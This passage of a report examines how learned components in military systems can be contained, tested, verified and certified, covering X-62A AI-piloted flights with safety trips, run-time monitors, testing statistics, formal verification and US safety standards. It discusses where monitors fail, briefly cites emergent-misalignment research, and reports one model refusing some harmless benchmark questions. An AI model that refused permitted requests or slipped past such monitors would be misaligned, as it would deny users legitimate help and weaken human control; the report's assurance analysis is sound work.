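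### Learned pilots in a fighter jet

The F-16 in those tests was the X-62A VISTA, which the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for experiments. It is the best-known example of containment around a learned military system. According to Edwards Air Force Base, rules had historically prohibited machine learning because of the high risk and the lack of independent control. The X-62A provides that control through safety pilots on board, who can switch the AI off, and through automatic safety trips. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues explain in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (2022) that the trips confine experiments to a small part of what the aircraft can do. If the speed, load or angle to the airflow goes outside the allowed range, the trips disconnect the experimental controller and return control to the safety pilot.

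Hobbs and colleagues, most of them from or working with the Air Force Research Laboratory, combined these protections with STPA. They analysed a hypothetical test in which a neural network flies a wingman into formation with a crewed aircraft. Before examining any individual command, they had identified six hazards, such as flying too close to another aircraft, and 14 scenarios that could lead to them, such as losing the satellite signal or flying through the other jet's wake. Identifying these did not require a trained network. But the test plan also assumed daylight, good weather, no enemy and a lead aircraft flying a planned route, and it relied on the pilots and ground crew to notice if the flight left these conditions, which defined the operational design domain.

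Learned pilots first flew the X-62A in December 2022. The Aviationist's *AI Flew X-62 VISTA During Simulated Dogfight Against Manned F-16* (2024) reports 12 flights that month, all against simulated opponents. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems but some differences from the simulation results. In 2023 the learned pilots flew against a real F-16 flown by a human. AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* counts 21 test flights and describes the aircraft passing less than half a mile apart at 1,200 miles an hour. The safety pilots never had to take over.

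That record is impressive but small. Even if every flight counts as an independent trial, 21 flights without an intervention are statistically compatible with a true intervention rate of about one in eight. The engineers also kept changing the software, sometimes within a day (Breaking Defense, 2024), so the flights did not all test the same version of the AI pilot. The flights mainly tested whether the AI could fly safely near another aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that officials would not say who won the dogfights because the results were classified.

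*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticised the X-62A for lacking real-world sensors, a contested environment and uncooperative opponents. The Air Force has since dealt with the lack of sensors. In tests announced in August 2026, AI agents used an infrared sensor to find their targets and flew 27 intercepts over eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). The target was a T-38 training jet (Ryan, 2026, *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*). The approach is also spreading to ordinary aircraft. In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent had flown a converted F-16 from the operational fleet, with a human supervising.

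### A tank or a school bus

A monitor can enforce a minimum height because flying below it is wrong whatever the reason. It cannot check the scout vehicle's recogniser in the same way, because the output "tank" is correct when the object is a tank but deadly when it is a school bus. To check whether the output is safe, the monitor would have to identify the object, which is the recogniser's job. If a simple, verified program could do that, the army would use it instead of the recogniser.

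Containment therefore works best when the danger shows up in a quantity that an instrument can measure independently, such as height, speed or position. Such measurements sometimes help with identification too. No airliner in service flies at three times the speed of sound, so a battery that fires only at objects that fast will not fire at airliners, however badly its classifier performs. But a friendly and a hostile fighter may be the same model of aircraft, and no equally simple measurement distinguishes a tank from a bus in a camera image.

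Even a limit on movement can depend on difficult perception. In the formation test that Hobbs and colleagues planned, the monitor calculates the distance between the two aircraft from their reported positions. An enemy aircraft will not report its position, so a monitor in combat would have to get it from a sensor. If the software that interprets the sensor is learned, the monitor may make the same mistakes as the controller it checks.

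The backup is also a problem. For an aircraft at a safe height, a level turn is nearly always harmless. For an air-defence battery, the obvious backup is to hold fire, which protects a friendly aircraft but may let a missile through to a city. Holding fire is a good backup when waiting does little harm, as with a parked vehicle that the scout can look at again from another side, but a poor one when the battery has seconds to respond.

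Designers can still limit the damage without knowing when the classifier will be wrong. Suppose the battery can launch only two missiles before a person has to reset it, and each missile can destroy one aircraft. However the classifier fails, it cannot cause the loss of more than two friendly aircraft between resets, and an engineer can derive that limit from the design alone. But the battery would need at least 24 resets to fire once at each drone in a swarm of 50. Designers can also set zones where the system may never fire, which protect a school however the classifier fails, as long as somebody has recorded the school's location correctly.

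For decisions inside those limits, the usual monitor is a person. An operator who has time, a clear picture and another source of information may well catch the recogniser's mistakes, but one who sees only a blurred shape labelled "tank" has little to check the label against. A single person checking targets at the pace of the first day of the Iran campaign would have had 86 seconds for each. To decide whether that is enough, a commander needs to know how often, and in what conditions, the recogniser mislabels a bus as a tank. Somebody has to find that out from the trained model.

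## Can testing or inspecting the trained model supply what the design cannot?

Once the track classifier exists, the engineer can do more than read the documents. She can run it on as many tracks as she can collect and count the mistakes, or examine the weights.

### The rule of three

Suppose she tests the classifier on n friendly aircraft and it labels none of them hostile. If its true error rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, she rules out any error rate that would have made a clean run less than 5% likely. The highest rate she can't rule out satisfies

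(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, an engineer who tests a classifier on 3,000 friendly aircraft without a mistake can be 95% confident that its error rate on such aircraft is below 1 in 1,000. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1 million, she needs 3 million aircraft, or about 4.7 million if the classifier makes one mistake.

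A computer can run a small classifier on 3 million tracks quickly, but collecting that many at the data plan's rate of 50,000 labelled tracks a year would take 60 years, even if every track were a friendly aircraft. Cutting each flight into a hundred pieces wouldn't speed this up, because the rule applies only to independent tests, and a classifier that mislabels a tanker at noon will probably still mislabel it a minute later.

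Software engineers faced this problem long before machine learning. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing, so a tester with one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies, the expected wait would be 114 years.

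Repairing the program as bugs appear does not help enough. Butler and Finelli took data from an experiment in which a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Repairing a learned component is even more awkward. A programmer who fixes a bug in ordinary code may change three lines and can argue that the rest of the program behaves as before, but retraining can change every weight, so the engineer has to restart the testing.

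The argument is weaker for systems that receive few inputs. A flight controller handles ten or more a second, but Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a day would need only 1.32 years of testing to meet the same target, if testers can run each input in a tenth of a second. Ashmore (2014), of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in all. Littlewood writes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability levels anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

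A modest level of reliability may be enough. The fault tree for the air-defence battery needed an error rate of only 1 in 1,000 from its classifier. Testing can supply that number with 3,000 tracks, which take about three weeks to record, as long as the battery meets the same mix of aircraft in war as it did in the test.

### When the mix changes

An error rate depends on how common each condition is, as with the vehicles hidden under netting. Suppose the classifier mislabels every friendly aircraft that tows a decoy, and such aircraft make up 1 in 10,000 of the tracks recorded in peacetime. A test on 3,000 of these tracks has a 74% chance of containing none of them, so the classifier could easily pass without an error. If one friendly aircraft in ten tows a decoy in wartime, the same classifier will mislabel at least 10% of friendly aircraft, even though the engineer's statistics were correct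 for peacetime traffic.

A tester who knows how the mix of conditions will change can reweight her results. If an opponent chooses the conditions, she can't do this and instead needs to know the error rate in the worst condition the opponent can create. A low average error rate puts little limit on that number. A classifier can have an average error rate below 1 in 1,000 and still be wrong every time in some condition, if that condition makes up less than 1 in 1,000 of the test cases.

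She could test each combination of conditions separately. Ten yes-or-no factors, such as rain, jamming and a towed decoy, give 1,024 combinations, and 3,000 clean tests in each would take about 3.1 million tracks. Even then, the enemy might use an eleventh factor that the tests did not cover.

One of Kroll and Berzins's basic safety questions is whether an adversary can make a model perform worse than it did in testing. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a research roadmap written with the National Science Foundation and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, assumes that opponents will try. It expects them to probe a system repeatedly and adapt to what they learn, perhaps using AI that can make thousands of attempts a second. An opponent with that kind of access could run more tests than the designers did, and would need to find only one weakness.

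### What a stress test adds

A stress test examines the model under a specific condition suspected of causing errors. If the engineer suspects that towed decoys confuse the classifier, she needs about 300 tests on friendly aircraft with decoys, all without an error, to show that its error rate on them is below 1%. An ordinary test would need about 3 million tracks to include 300 such aircraft.

The saving comes entirely from her suspicion. Stress tests exposed large differences among equally accurate image models, and among equally accurate language models, but only because researchers had already thought to test pixelated pictures and swapped subjects. Similarly, no one will pay for 300 flights with decoys unless somebody thinks decoys might matter.

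Testers can partly get round this by hiring people, or writing programs, to look for failures without a list. DARPA wants tests that disrupt the environment without warning and use organised teams of attackers, because today's fixed tests "do not credibly predict real-world performance". The Marines who hid under a cardboard box searched this way and found failures that the robot's engineers had not written down. But this kind of search finds failures one at a time, and when it stops finding them, the testers don't know whether the system has others they haven't thought to look for.

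### High averages and unreliable answers

Even when testers know what kind of task to examine, the usual scoring can hide how often a model fails. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) started from elementary mistakes by AI models that people had posted on social media. The researchers wrote new questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The final set has 544 questions in 136 families, each with four close variants of one task.

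The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. But when a model had to answer all four variants correctly on four tries each, the same five averaged 85.8%. The table shows the results for three of the 18 models.

| Model | One try | Four tries at one question, all correct | Four tries at each of four variants, all correct |
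|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

Astra and Opus are less than seven points apart on one try and more than 29 points apart on the strictest measure. Opus also refused to answer some harmless questions, which lowered its score on that measure by about four points. A buyer who saw only the usual one-try score would probably underestimate the difference.

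The pattern of mistakes is more informative than the totals. If Astra's errors had fallen at random, it would have got all 16 tries right in only about 70% of families, since 0.978¹⁶ is about 0.70. It did much better because its errors were concentrated on a few questions it got wrong nearly every time. These failures are systematic, and each must have a trigger. Other models were less predictable. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got right only some of the time.

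The triggers were also narrow. A model that failed one question was only slightly more likely to fail the other three in its family. For the 12 best models, between 61% and 85% of the families with any failure had failures on just one question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, which accounted for 78 failed tries, compared with 11 for the other three together. Kelly and colleagues had checked that all four questions required the same logic. An engineer stress testing a model could therefore suspect the right kind of problem, try three examples of it and still miss the one that fails.

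The researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so these figures do not show how often models fail on easy questions in general. People answered one question per family and got 90.8% right, which is worse than the best models, but nobody measured how consistent they were.

The kinds of error are still relevant to target recognition. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, often by miscounting objects or misjudging a position. Partly hidden or overlapping objects contributed to 16% of the failures the researchers examined. Letting a model reason for longer helped much less with images than with text. Going from low to high reasoning effort raised Gemini 4 Carbon's strictest score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones.

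### Proving a property for every input

Any test leaves some inputs untried. Formal verification can cover every input in a stated region by proving that none of them leads to a forbidden output.

The proof uses the way many networks calculate. A common unit, called a ReLU, outputs max(0, x), so it passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Take a tiny network with one input x between 0 and 10:

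score = max(0, x − 1) − max(0, x − 3)

An analyst proves that the score never exceeds 2 by checking three cases. When x is below 1, both units output 0, so the score is 0. Between 1 and 3, only the first unit is active, so the score is x − 1, which is at most 2. Above 3, both units are active, so the score is (x − 1) − (x − 3) = 2. These cases cover every possible x, including values that no tester would try.

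Each unit is either active or not, so a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that avoids checking most of them. The program splits a unit into its two cases only when it can't settle the question otherwise, and it discards large groups of cases that contradict the stated limits on the input.

They tried it on ACAS Xu, a system under development to keep uncrewed aircraft from colliding with others. Its designers had stored the right advice for each situation in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, then trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five measurements, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. An earlier method of certifying such systems used 1.5 million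 simulated encounters. Even with no failures, the rule of three would have put the failure rate only below 1 in 500,000, and only for that mix of encounters.

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. The table gives five of the results.

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, in a stated range of positions and speeds, the network never outputs "clear of conflict" | Holds for all 42 networks checked |
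| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | Holds for 41 networks; no answer in time for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | Holds for 1 network; fails for 35 |
| If the vertical gap is large, the network never advises a strong turn | No answer in time for the 1 network checked |
| If the vertical gap is large and the last advice was "weak left", the network repeats it or outputs "clear of conflict" | Fails for the 1 network checked |

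For the last failure, an engineer could have filled in the "Cause" column with the exact encounter in which the network departed from the table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. For the 35 failures in the third row, the developers instead decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable and that the property was too strict. A proof is therefore useful only if somebody has written down the right property.

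The track classifier suits this method because it has only four inputs. The engineer could try to prove that it never labels an aircraft hostile if it flies between 9,000 and 12,000 metres at 220 to 260 metres a second, as an airliner would. If the proof succeeds, she can rule out that failure for every such track. If it fails, she gets a track that triggers the error. Even a successful proof leaves open whether the property is the right one, since an enemy bomber could fly like an airliner. For small components with measurable inputs, inspection can supply much of what the design documents lack.

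### How far proofs reach

Katz and colleagues also proved that checking such properties is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially longer as the network grows. Many problems are easier than the worst case, and the tools have improved greatly. Checking the first property in their study took more than four days of computing. In this year's international competition for verification tools, each ACAS Xu problem had a limit of 116 seconds.

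Interest in the competition has also grown. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports eight teams, and eleven took part in 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), still calls the verification of neural networks an open problem. The largest network in the 2026 tasks was an image classifier with 138 million weights. Other tasks used cut-down versions of modern designs, such as a vision transformer with two or three layers that classified only about 60% of pictures correctly, and an object detector that worked on images of 52 by 52 pixels.

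Most of the image tasks concern very small changes. The property to be proved is usually local robustness, which means that a network gives the same label to every image whose pixels all differ only slightly from those of a given picture. In one set of tasks, the designers had trained the networks specifically to make such proofs possible. One of these networks correctly classified 83.5% of a set of small photographs in ten classes. For 66.0% of the photographs, the leading tool could prove that the network would still give the right label if every colour value changed by up to two steps in 255. Across six such networks, about 5% of 60,000 checks produced no answer within 1,000 seconds. Another set of tasks covers movements of a robot's camera as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, whereas a scout vehicle crossing a field would shake its camera much more.

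The tools themselves can be wrong. The winner of the main track returned one result that was either incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, while the fourth-place tool returned 94. Ladner and colleagues would like every tool to eventually supply proofs that another program can check.

The main obstacle to verifying a target recogniser is formally stating what it should do, and faster tools would not remove it. Local robustness is easy to state because it refers only to pixel values. It doesn't require the label to be correct, so a network that robustly calls a particular bus a tank would satisfy it. The army needs the recogniser to output "tank" only when the picture contains a tank. Stating that formally would require a formula that takes the brightness of each pixel and is true for exactly the pictures that contain a tank. As with the simple monitor, anyone who had such a formula could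 use it in place of the recogniser. The National Academies raise the same difficulty with cars, and conclude that developers have to fall back on testing.

A set of competition tasks offers a partial solution for a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. The designers joined this network to a second one that generates the images. The combined network takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that vary the surroundings, so an engineer can state properties in those terms. She could then try to prove, for example, that an aircraft to the left of the centre line always steers right. But the proof would cover only images that the second network can generate, and engineers would still need testing to find out whether a real camera in fog produces others.

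### Reading failures from the weights

Interpretability researchers study a model's weights and internal activity to work out how it reaches its outputs. If this worked well enough, an engineer could find a network's failure modes by inspecting it, much as she found them by reading the corridor rule.

An inspector can predict some failures of a very small model by reading its weights. In one of its training runs, the invented vehicle classifier gave a weight of 0.4 to shape and 0.6 to background. Anyone who sees those two numbers can tell, without testing the classifier on any pictures, that it will call a friendly vehicle in woodland hostile. But a large network has millions of weights, and few of them correspond to anything as simple as "background".

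Researchers therefore look for larger patterns. They might find that a group of units is active whenever a picture contains trees. That is only a correlation, since the network may not use those units to choose the label. To test for a cause, they can run the network on a picture of a vehicle in woodland, copy the activity of those units into a run on a picture of the same vehicle on a road, and see whether the label changes. If it does, they have found part of a failure mode and have some idea of what triggers it. DARPA says that many current methods find only correlations and that interpretability does not yet scale to large models.

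The best evidence that internal measurements can predict a failure in advance comes from Li, Dai and colleagues, who ranked test prompts before any fine-tuning. But their ranking predicted where emergent misalignment would appear, a failure other researchers had already discovered by running models.

The Shapley values that Li, Yang and colleagues calculated for radar networks had a similar limitation, since radar researchers had been warning about the background for nearly 20 years. There seems to be little evidence so far that interpretability has revealed an unsuspected kind of failure in a model of realistic size before anyone observed it.

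DARPA's roadmap treats such predictions as a goal. It describes the existing work on causes as promising but academic, and warns that automated explanations may be "fluent but unfaithful", which would make people trust a system more than they should. DARPA is asking for research proposals, so it has some reason to emphasise what is missing, but the roadmap draws on a workshop with eight leading AI companies, which would presumably have mentioned a method that already worked.

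### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An engineer who can't list the inputs that cause errors might settle for an alarm that goes off when one arrives. A typical detector records the network's internal activity on the training data, measures how far the activity on a new input is from that record, and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a chosen threshold.

The usefulness of a detector for unfamiliar inputs depends on how common those inputs are. Suppose it flags nine in ten unfamiliar tracks and raises a false alarm on 5% of familiar ones. In peacetime, perhaps 10 tracks in 10,000 are unfamiliar. The operator then gets about 9 real alarms and 500 false ones, and will probably learn to ignore them. If half of 10,000 tracks are unfamiliar on the first day of a war, the operator gets 4,500 real alarms and 250 false ones. The alarms are now worth checking, but there are far too many to check,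 and the detector misses another 500 unfamiliar tracks.

Those error rates are invented, and real ones depend heavily on what the detector has to notice. *Humanity's First Exam* offers some indirect evidence on whether language models give a warning when they are wrong. An AI judge looked for any expression of doubt in 1,492 failed answers and found it in 39% of those from Anthropic's models, 14% from Google's and 7% from OpenAI's. A second judge put the figures at 26%, 10% and 6%, so by either count most mistakes came without a warning. The false-alarm rate is unknown, because Kelly and colleagues did not check how often the models expressed doubt about correct answers.

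Some models also treated unfamiliar questions as familiar ones. In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model relied on a false premise in the question or gave the well-known solution to a riddle even though the researchers had changed an important detail.

According to the National Academies, once an unfamiliar object has been detected, developers still need to collect data on it, retrain the system and adjust how it responds. Each retraining also restarts the count of tests without a failure.

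### DARPA's search for guarantees

DARPA is also looking for a more general approach than testing models or verifying them one property at a time. Its Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ) programme, which opened to proposals in June 2024, seeks mathematical guarantees of what a model can do (DARPA, 2024). The programme's hypothesis is that mathematics, together with better measurement and modelling, can establish when a capability will appear, when it will not, and why. DARPA objects that current evaluation resembles giving a person a quiz, with no reason to expect the same answers if someone rewords the questions, let alone in real use.

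One group in the programme develops theories that predict, with formal guarantees, the outputs of transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The other group tests those predictions on full-sized models. The software company Kitware has a $3.7 million contract for the testing and plans to include difficult problems from outside the usual data (*Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings*, 2025). This arrangement is sensible because a theorem about a simplified network may not hold for a real one.

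The programme has not yet published a guarantee for a working model. Patrick Shafto, who runs it, assessed it after a year in a talk at a machine-learning conference in July 2026. His abstract, *Combining theory and benchmarks*, refers to "promising avenues" but also says there is "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment". Kitware's *Advancing the Science of Foundation Model Performance at ICML 2026* (2026) mentions one sign of progress, the use of AI to translate the new theories into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

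AI has become very good at mathematics, so a shortage of proofs may not hold the programme back for long. But a theorem about performance in new conditions needs an assumption about how those conditions relate to the old ones. Researchers may be able to state that assumption precisely when the new conditions are rewordings of a question. On a battlefield, somebody would have to describe in advance what the enemy might do to the inputs, and a guarantee would cover only those actions.

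## What do military safety rules ask for?

Before a US programme can put the scout vehicle's recogniser into service, its engineers must satisfy written safety rules. The main ones are in MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's system safety standard, which the department issued in 2012 and amended in September 2023. The standard relies on estimates of how likely a mishap is for hardware, but mostly replaces them with a list of checks for software. The strictest checks assume that somebody can read the code.

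### Severity, probability and control

Engineers first give each hazard a severity and a probability. A mishap is Catastrophic if, for example, it could kill someone or cost at least $10 million. Probability levels run from Frequent down to Improbable, with a separate level for eliminated hazards. A matrix then combines severity and probability into a risk level. For a catastrophic mishap, the risk is High if the probability is Occasional or higher, Serious if Remote, and Medium if Improbable.

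The air-defence battery with the hand-written rule had roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of shooting down a friendly aircraft during its service life. An engineer would probably call that Remote, which makes the risk Serious. If she installed the learned classifier and assumed it always fails, which is the extreme case of the Navy study's advice, her estimate would rise to about 63%. That is at least Occasional, so the risk would be High.

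The standard does not accept failure rates for software. It describes the failure probability of a single software function as "difficult at best" to determine, and it rules out estimates from historical data because most software is written for one application. The lack of a trustworthy failure rate for learned components is therefore less of a problem for this standard than for a fault tree, since the standard already does without such rates for ordinary programs.

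Under the military safety standard, an analyst rates how much control the software has over anything dangerous. The five control categories run from Autonomous, where nothing can reliably intervene between the software and a mishap, to No Safety Impact. The category and the severity of the possible mishap together give a criticality index from 1 to 5. This index sets the level of rigour, which is how thoroughly the programme must analyse and test the software.

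### One recogniser, four ways to use it

The table applies this scheme to the scout's recogniser. Every row is rated Catastrophic for severity, because mistaking a school bus for a tank could get the passengers killed.

| How the army uses the label | Control category | Criticality index | Required checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator sees it alongside other information and decides whether to order fire | 4, Influential | 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety testing |
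| The operator relies on it for a critical decision, but several independent safeguards cover each hazard | 3, Redundant Fault Tolerant | 2 | The same, plus analysis of the design |
| The guns fire on it unless an independent safeguard stops them in time | 2, Semi-Autonomous | 1 | The same, plus analysis of the code |
| The guns fire on it and nothing can reliably stop them | 1, Autonomous | 1 | The same as for Semi-Autonomous |

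The recogniser has the same weights in all four rows. When it only advises the operator, the programme can comply without anyone examining how it distinguishes a tank from a bus. That is sensible if the operator checks the label, but an operator with too little time or information to do so provides almost no oversight, and the programme still gets the lighter scrutiny.

The standard offers some protection against this. It ranks remedies by how well they work, from removing the hazard from the design down to procedures, training and protective equipment. If a mishap could be catastrophic or critical, engineers should avoid relying on that last group alone. An instruction to double-check labels would therefore not be enough by itself. A zone around the school in which the guns cannot fire ranks higher because it is an engineered feature.

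A programme that can't finish the checks for index 1 must record the software's contribution to risk as High. Its manager then decides whether to pay for the missing work or seek formal acceptance of the risk, which a representative of the users must agree to. With a learned component, money may not help, because nobody knows how to do a meaningful code review of 10 million weights. The manager would then have to get the risk accepted or redesign the system so that the recogniser has less control. The standard therefore allows a learned component that fires weapons, if somebody with the authority to accept the risk does so.

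### Which checks need readable code?

The standard describes the checks only in broad terms. *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), a guide from the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities, gives more detail in a long table of tasks for each level of rigour. Five of the tasks in the design, coding and testing phases apply only at the highest level. All five depend on the structure of the code, as comparing the corridor rule with the learned recogniser shows.

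| Task | Corridor rule | Learned recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| Follow every path through a safety function | Three comparisons lead to one of two labels | Every picture goes through much the same multiplications |
| Check that each variable and statement has a predefined behaviour | "Height" has a stated limit of 3,000 metres | Nobody defined what any one weight should do |
| Walk through the code, and inspect it for faults (two tasks) | A reader may notice the problem with storms | A reader can confirm only that the arithmetic is right |
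| Test the separate effect of each condition | Vary position, height and speed one at a time | The code contains no conditions about vehicles |

A team could complete some of these tasks for a neural network and learn almost nothing about how it behaves. At all but the lowest level of rigour, the guide also requires tests that execute every statement in the program. The program that runs a network can be little more than a loop of multiplications and additions, so testing a recogniser on a single picture of a tank may achieve full or nearly full coverage.

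Other tasks carry over better to learned systems. Testers can trace each safety requirement to a test, check simulations against real hardware, and repeat all the tests of a function after any change, though this becomes expensive because each retraining means starting the tests again. The guide also calls for tests with abnormal inputs, such as zeros, invalid values and numbers outside the permitted range. These tests would naturally include an all-black picture but not a picture of a muddy bus at dusk, because every pixel in the bus picture has a normal value.

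The customer and the developer may tailor the table if they record their reasons, so a programme could replace the code reviews. One possible replacement is a set of 14 tasks from Bruce Nagy, co-author of the Navy hazard-analysis proposal. Green (2023) describes the tasks, which run from requirements through the choice of algorithm to testing, in *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*. Each task consists of questions for the developers, and the degree of confidence they need determines which tasks apply. Green also expects new analyses of the data, including an FMEA for data sets.

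The Pentagon has begun to teach this approach. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *Workforce Development*, describe an introductory online course for engineers based partly on guidance about machine learning and levels of rigour. It covers a criticality index for learned safety functions and how to recognise evidence that a team has completed the AI tasks. The overall scheme is thus the one used for ordinary software, plus tasks that examine the data and the training process. These tasks have the same strengths and limits as an FMEA of the training process.

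### A revision that has taken more than five years

Air Force staff drafted a successor, MIL-STD-882F, in January 2021. According to Green, the cover letter said that software safety analysis had long assumed that software is deterministic, and called the existing standard's guidance on machine learning and AI "woefully lacking". The draft added AI to the software assurance process and defined some tasks for contractors, but its criticality matrix and index for AI were unfinished.

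In February 2021 the Department of Defense decided to set up a working group to consider whether to revise the standard, cancel it or adopt one from outside government. US law requires federal agencies to use outside standards where practical. The group identified 31 candidates and found only one worth a full evaluation (Hales, 2023, *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*). The group rejected that candidate in December 2022, partly because it had no mandatory risk matrix and its wording would not bind contractors. The council that oversees defence standards then told the group to list the existing standard's gaps and ask standards organisations whether they could supply something better.

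In mid-2023, the group expected to analyse the gaps in two or three months. DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that in October 2024 it had identified 62 gaps and was still discussing their priority, but they did not say how many concerned AI. If the council agreed to keep the standard, the Air Force would publish 882F and then decide what to put in a further instalment, 882G.

Meanwhile, the department issued Change 1 to the existing edition in September 2023, mainly to add measures to protect civilians. Hales lists a new definition of civilian harm, a requirement to identify the relevant design requirements, and minor edits, but no change to the treatment of software. The plan behind the change mentioned features such as aborting a weapon after launch. Such a feature could save the school bus even if the recogniser had misclassified it, provided somebody noticed the error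 while the weapon was in flight.

882F does not appear to have been published. A rule the Department of the Air Force (2026) issued in May 2026 still refers to 882E, and the catalogue entry in GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) still listed Change 1 as the current version in June 2026. The standard in force apparently still has no guidance on AI, almost six years after the Air Force called such guidance woefully lacking.

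### The 2025 test guidebook

Guidance on testing has changed more. The Department of Defense wrote its February 2025 guidebook for government teams that test AI-enabled systems during development. The guidebook lists five recurring challenges, all of which it attributes to machine learning: unpredictable outputs, sensitivity to small changes in input, complex and opaque models, high-dimensional parameter spaces, and a complex dependence on the training data.

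These challenges undermine a test method often used for physical systems, which is to measure performance under a range of conditions and interpolate between them. Interpolation relies on smoothness, which a classifier's labels lack, and the guidebook warns that the method tends to overestimate how predictable a learned system is. It recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately, and searching for the worst cases by using each test's result to help choose the next test.

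The guidebook also calls for testing the training data. A 2024 department instruction requires teams to verify and validate the data and models they use, and officials to accredit them for a specific purpose. The guidebook applies this to machine learning. Testers check whether the labels are correct, whether the examples cover the intended mission, and whether any artificial examples are a fair substitute for real ones. Developers should also supply a "data card" that records the data's origin and known limitations.

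Some of its advice applies before there is a model to test. In one example, the contract for a chemical-weapons detector rewards only catching attacks. Training will then penalise missed attacks heavily, and the detector may raise so many false alarms that soldiers can't use it. An engineer can predict the excess of false alarms from the contract and the loss, but not which harmless chemicals will cause them.

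The section on hazard analysis is less useful for finding failures in advance. It presents a scheme that Missy Cummings, an engineering professor, applied to two accidents involving Cruise self-driving cars, one that dragged a pedestrian and one that hit an articulated bus. In the scheme, oversight, design, maintenance and testing are slices of Swiss cheese, and an accident happens when holes in all the slices line up. The holes in these cases included missing state standards, out-of-date lane maps and neural networks that could not predict the consequences of another car's encounter with a pedestrian.

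Someone could have discovered that the maps were outdated without studying the networks. The networks' limitation was much easier to name after the accident. A team that applied the scheme to the track classifier would get four sensible headings but would still have to find what belonged under them.

The guidebook leaves several subjects to later editions, including generative AI, a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning (the trial-and-error training often used for flight control), more detail on verifying data and models, and the testers' role in risk management and safety engineering. For details of safety engineering, it refers readers to MIL-STD-882E, which requires engineers to analyse the code.

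### Autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 adds requirements for autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. According to the Department of Defense's guidebook, the 2023 version requires a senior panel to review such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding.

At the earlier review, the panel looks at a design and a plan. The design must allow commanders to exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force, and must account for the risk to anyone who is not a target. The weapon must also complete an engagement within the time the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask for new orders. An engineer can enforce that time limit with a clock, without knowing how the target recogniser fails.

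The test plan must be adequate to establish reliability under realistic conditions, including possible action by an adversary. How much testing is enough depends on the consequences of an unintended engagement. The rules require evidence about the weapon as built, but they don't specify how many tests are needed. For the track classifier, one panel might accept 3,000 clean tests, while another might want 300 more with towed decoys.

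Before a weapon is fielded, the panel checks that testing is complete and that the developers have shown they can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour that appears later. The second requirement is realistic because it assumes that testing will miss some failures. But correcting a learned component means retraining and retesting it, so in wartime a commander may have to choose between a model with a known failure and a retrained one that nobody has had time to test.

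The scout's recogniser would not normally need these reviews, because an operator decides whether to fire. As with the control categories, how strict the rules are depends heavily on what that decision amounts to in practice.

### Safety cases

British military safety work relies more on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. For the scout, the main claim might be that the recogniser's mistakes will not lead to attacks on civilians during daylight patrols in one region. Supporting claims might be that the training data cover the region's vehicles, that the model classified none of 3,000 independently photographed buses as a tank, and that the operator always sees the picture. Each claim needs its own evidence, and critics can challenge any claim.

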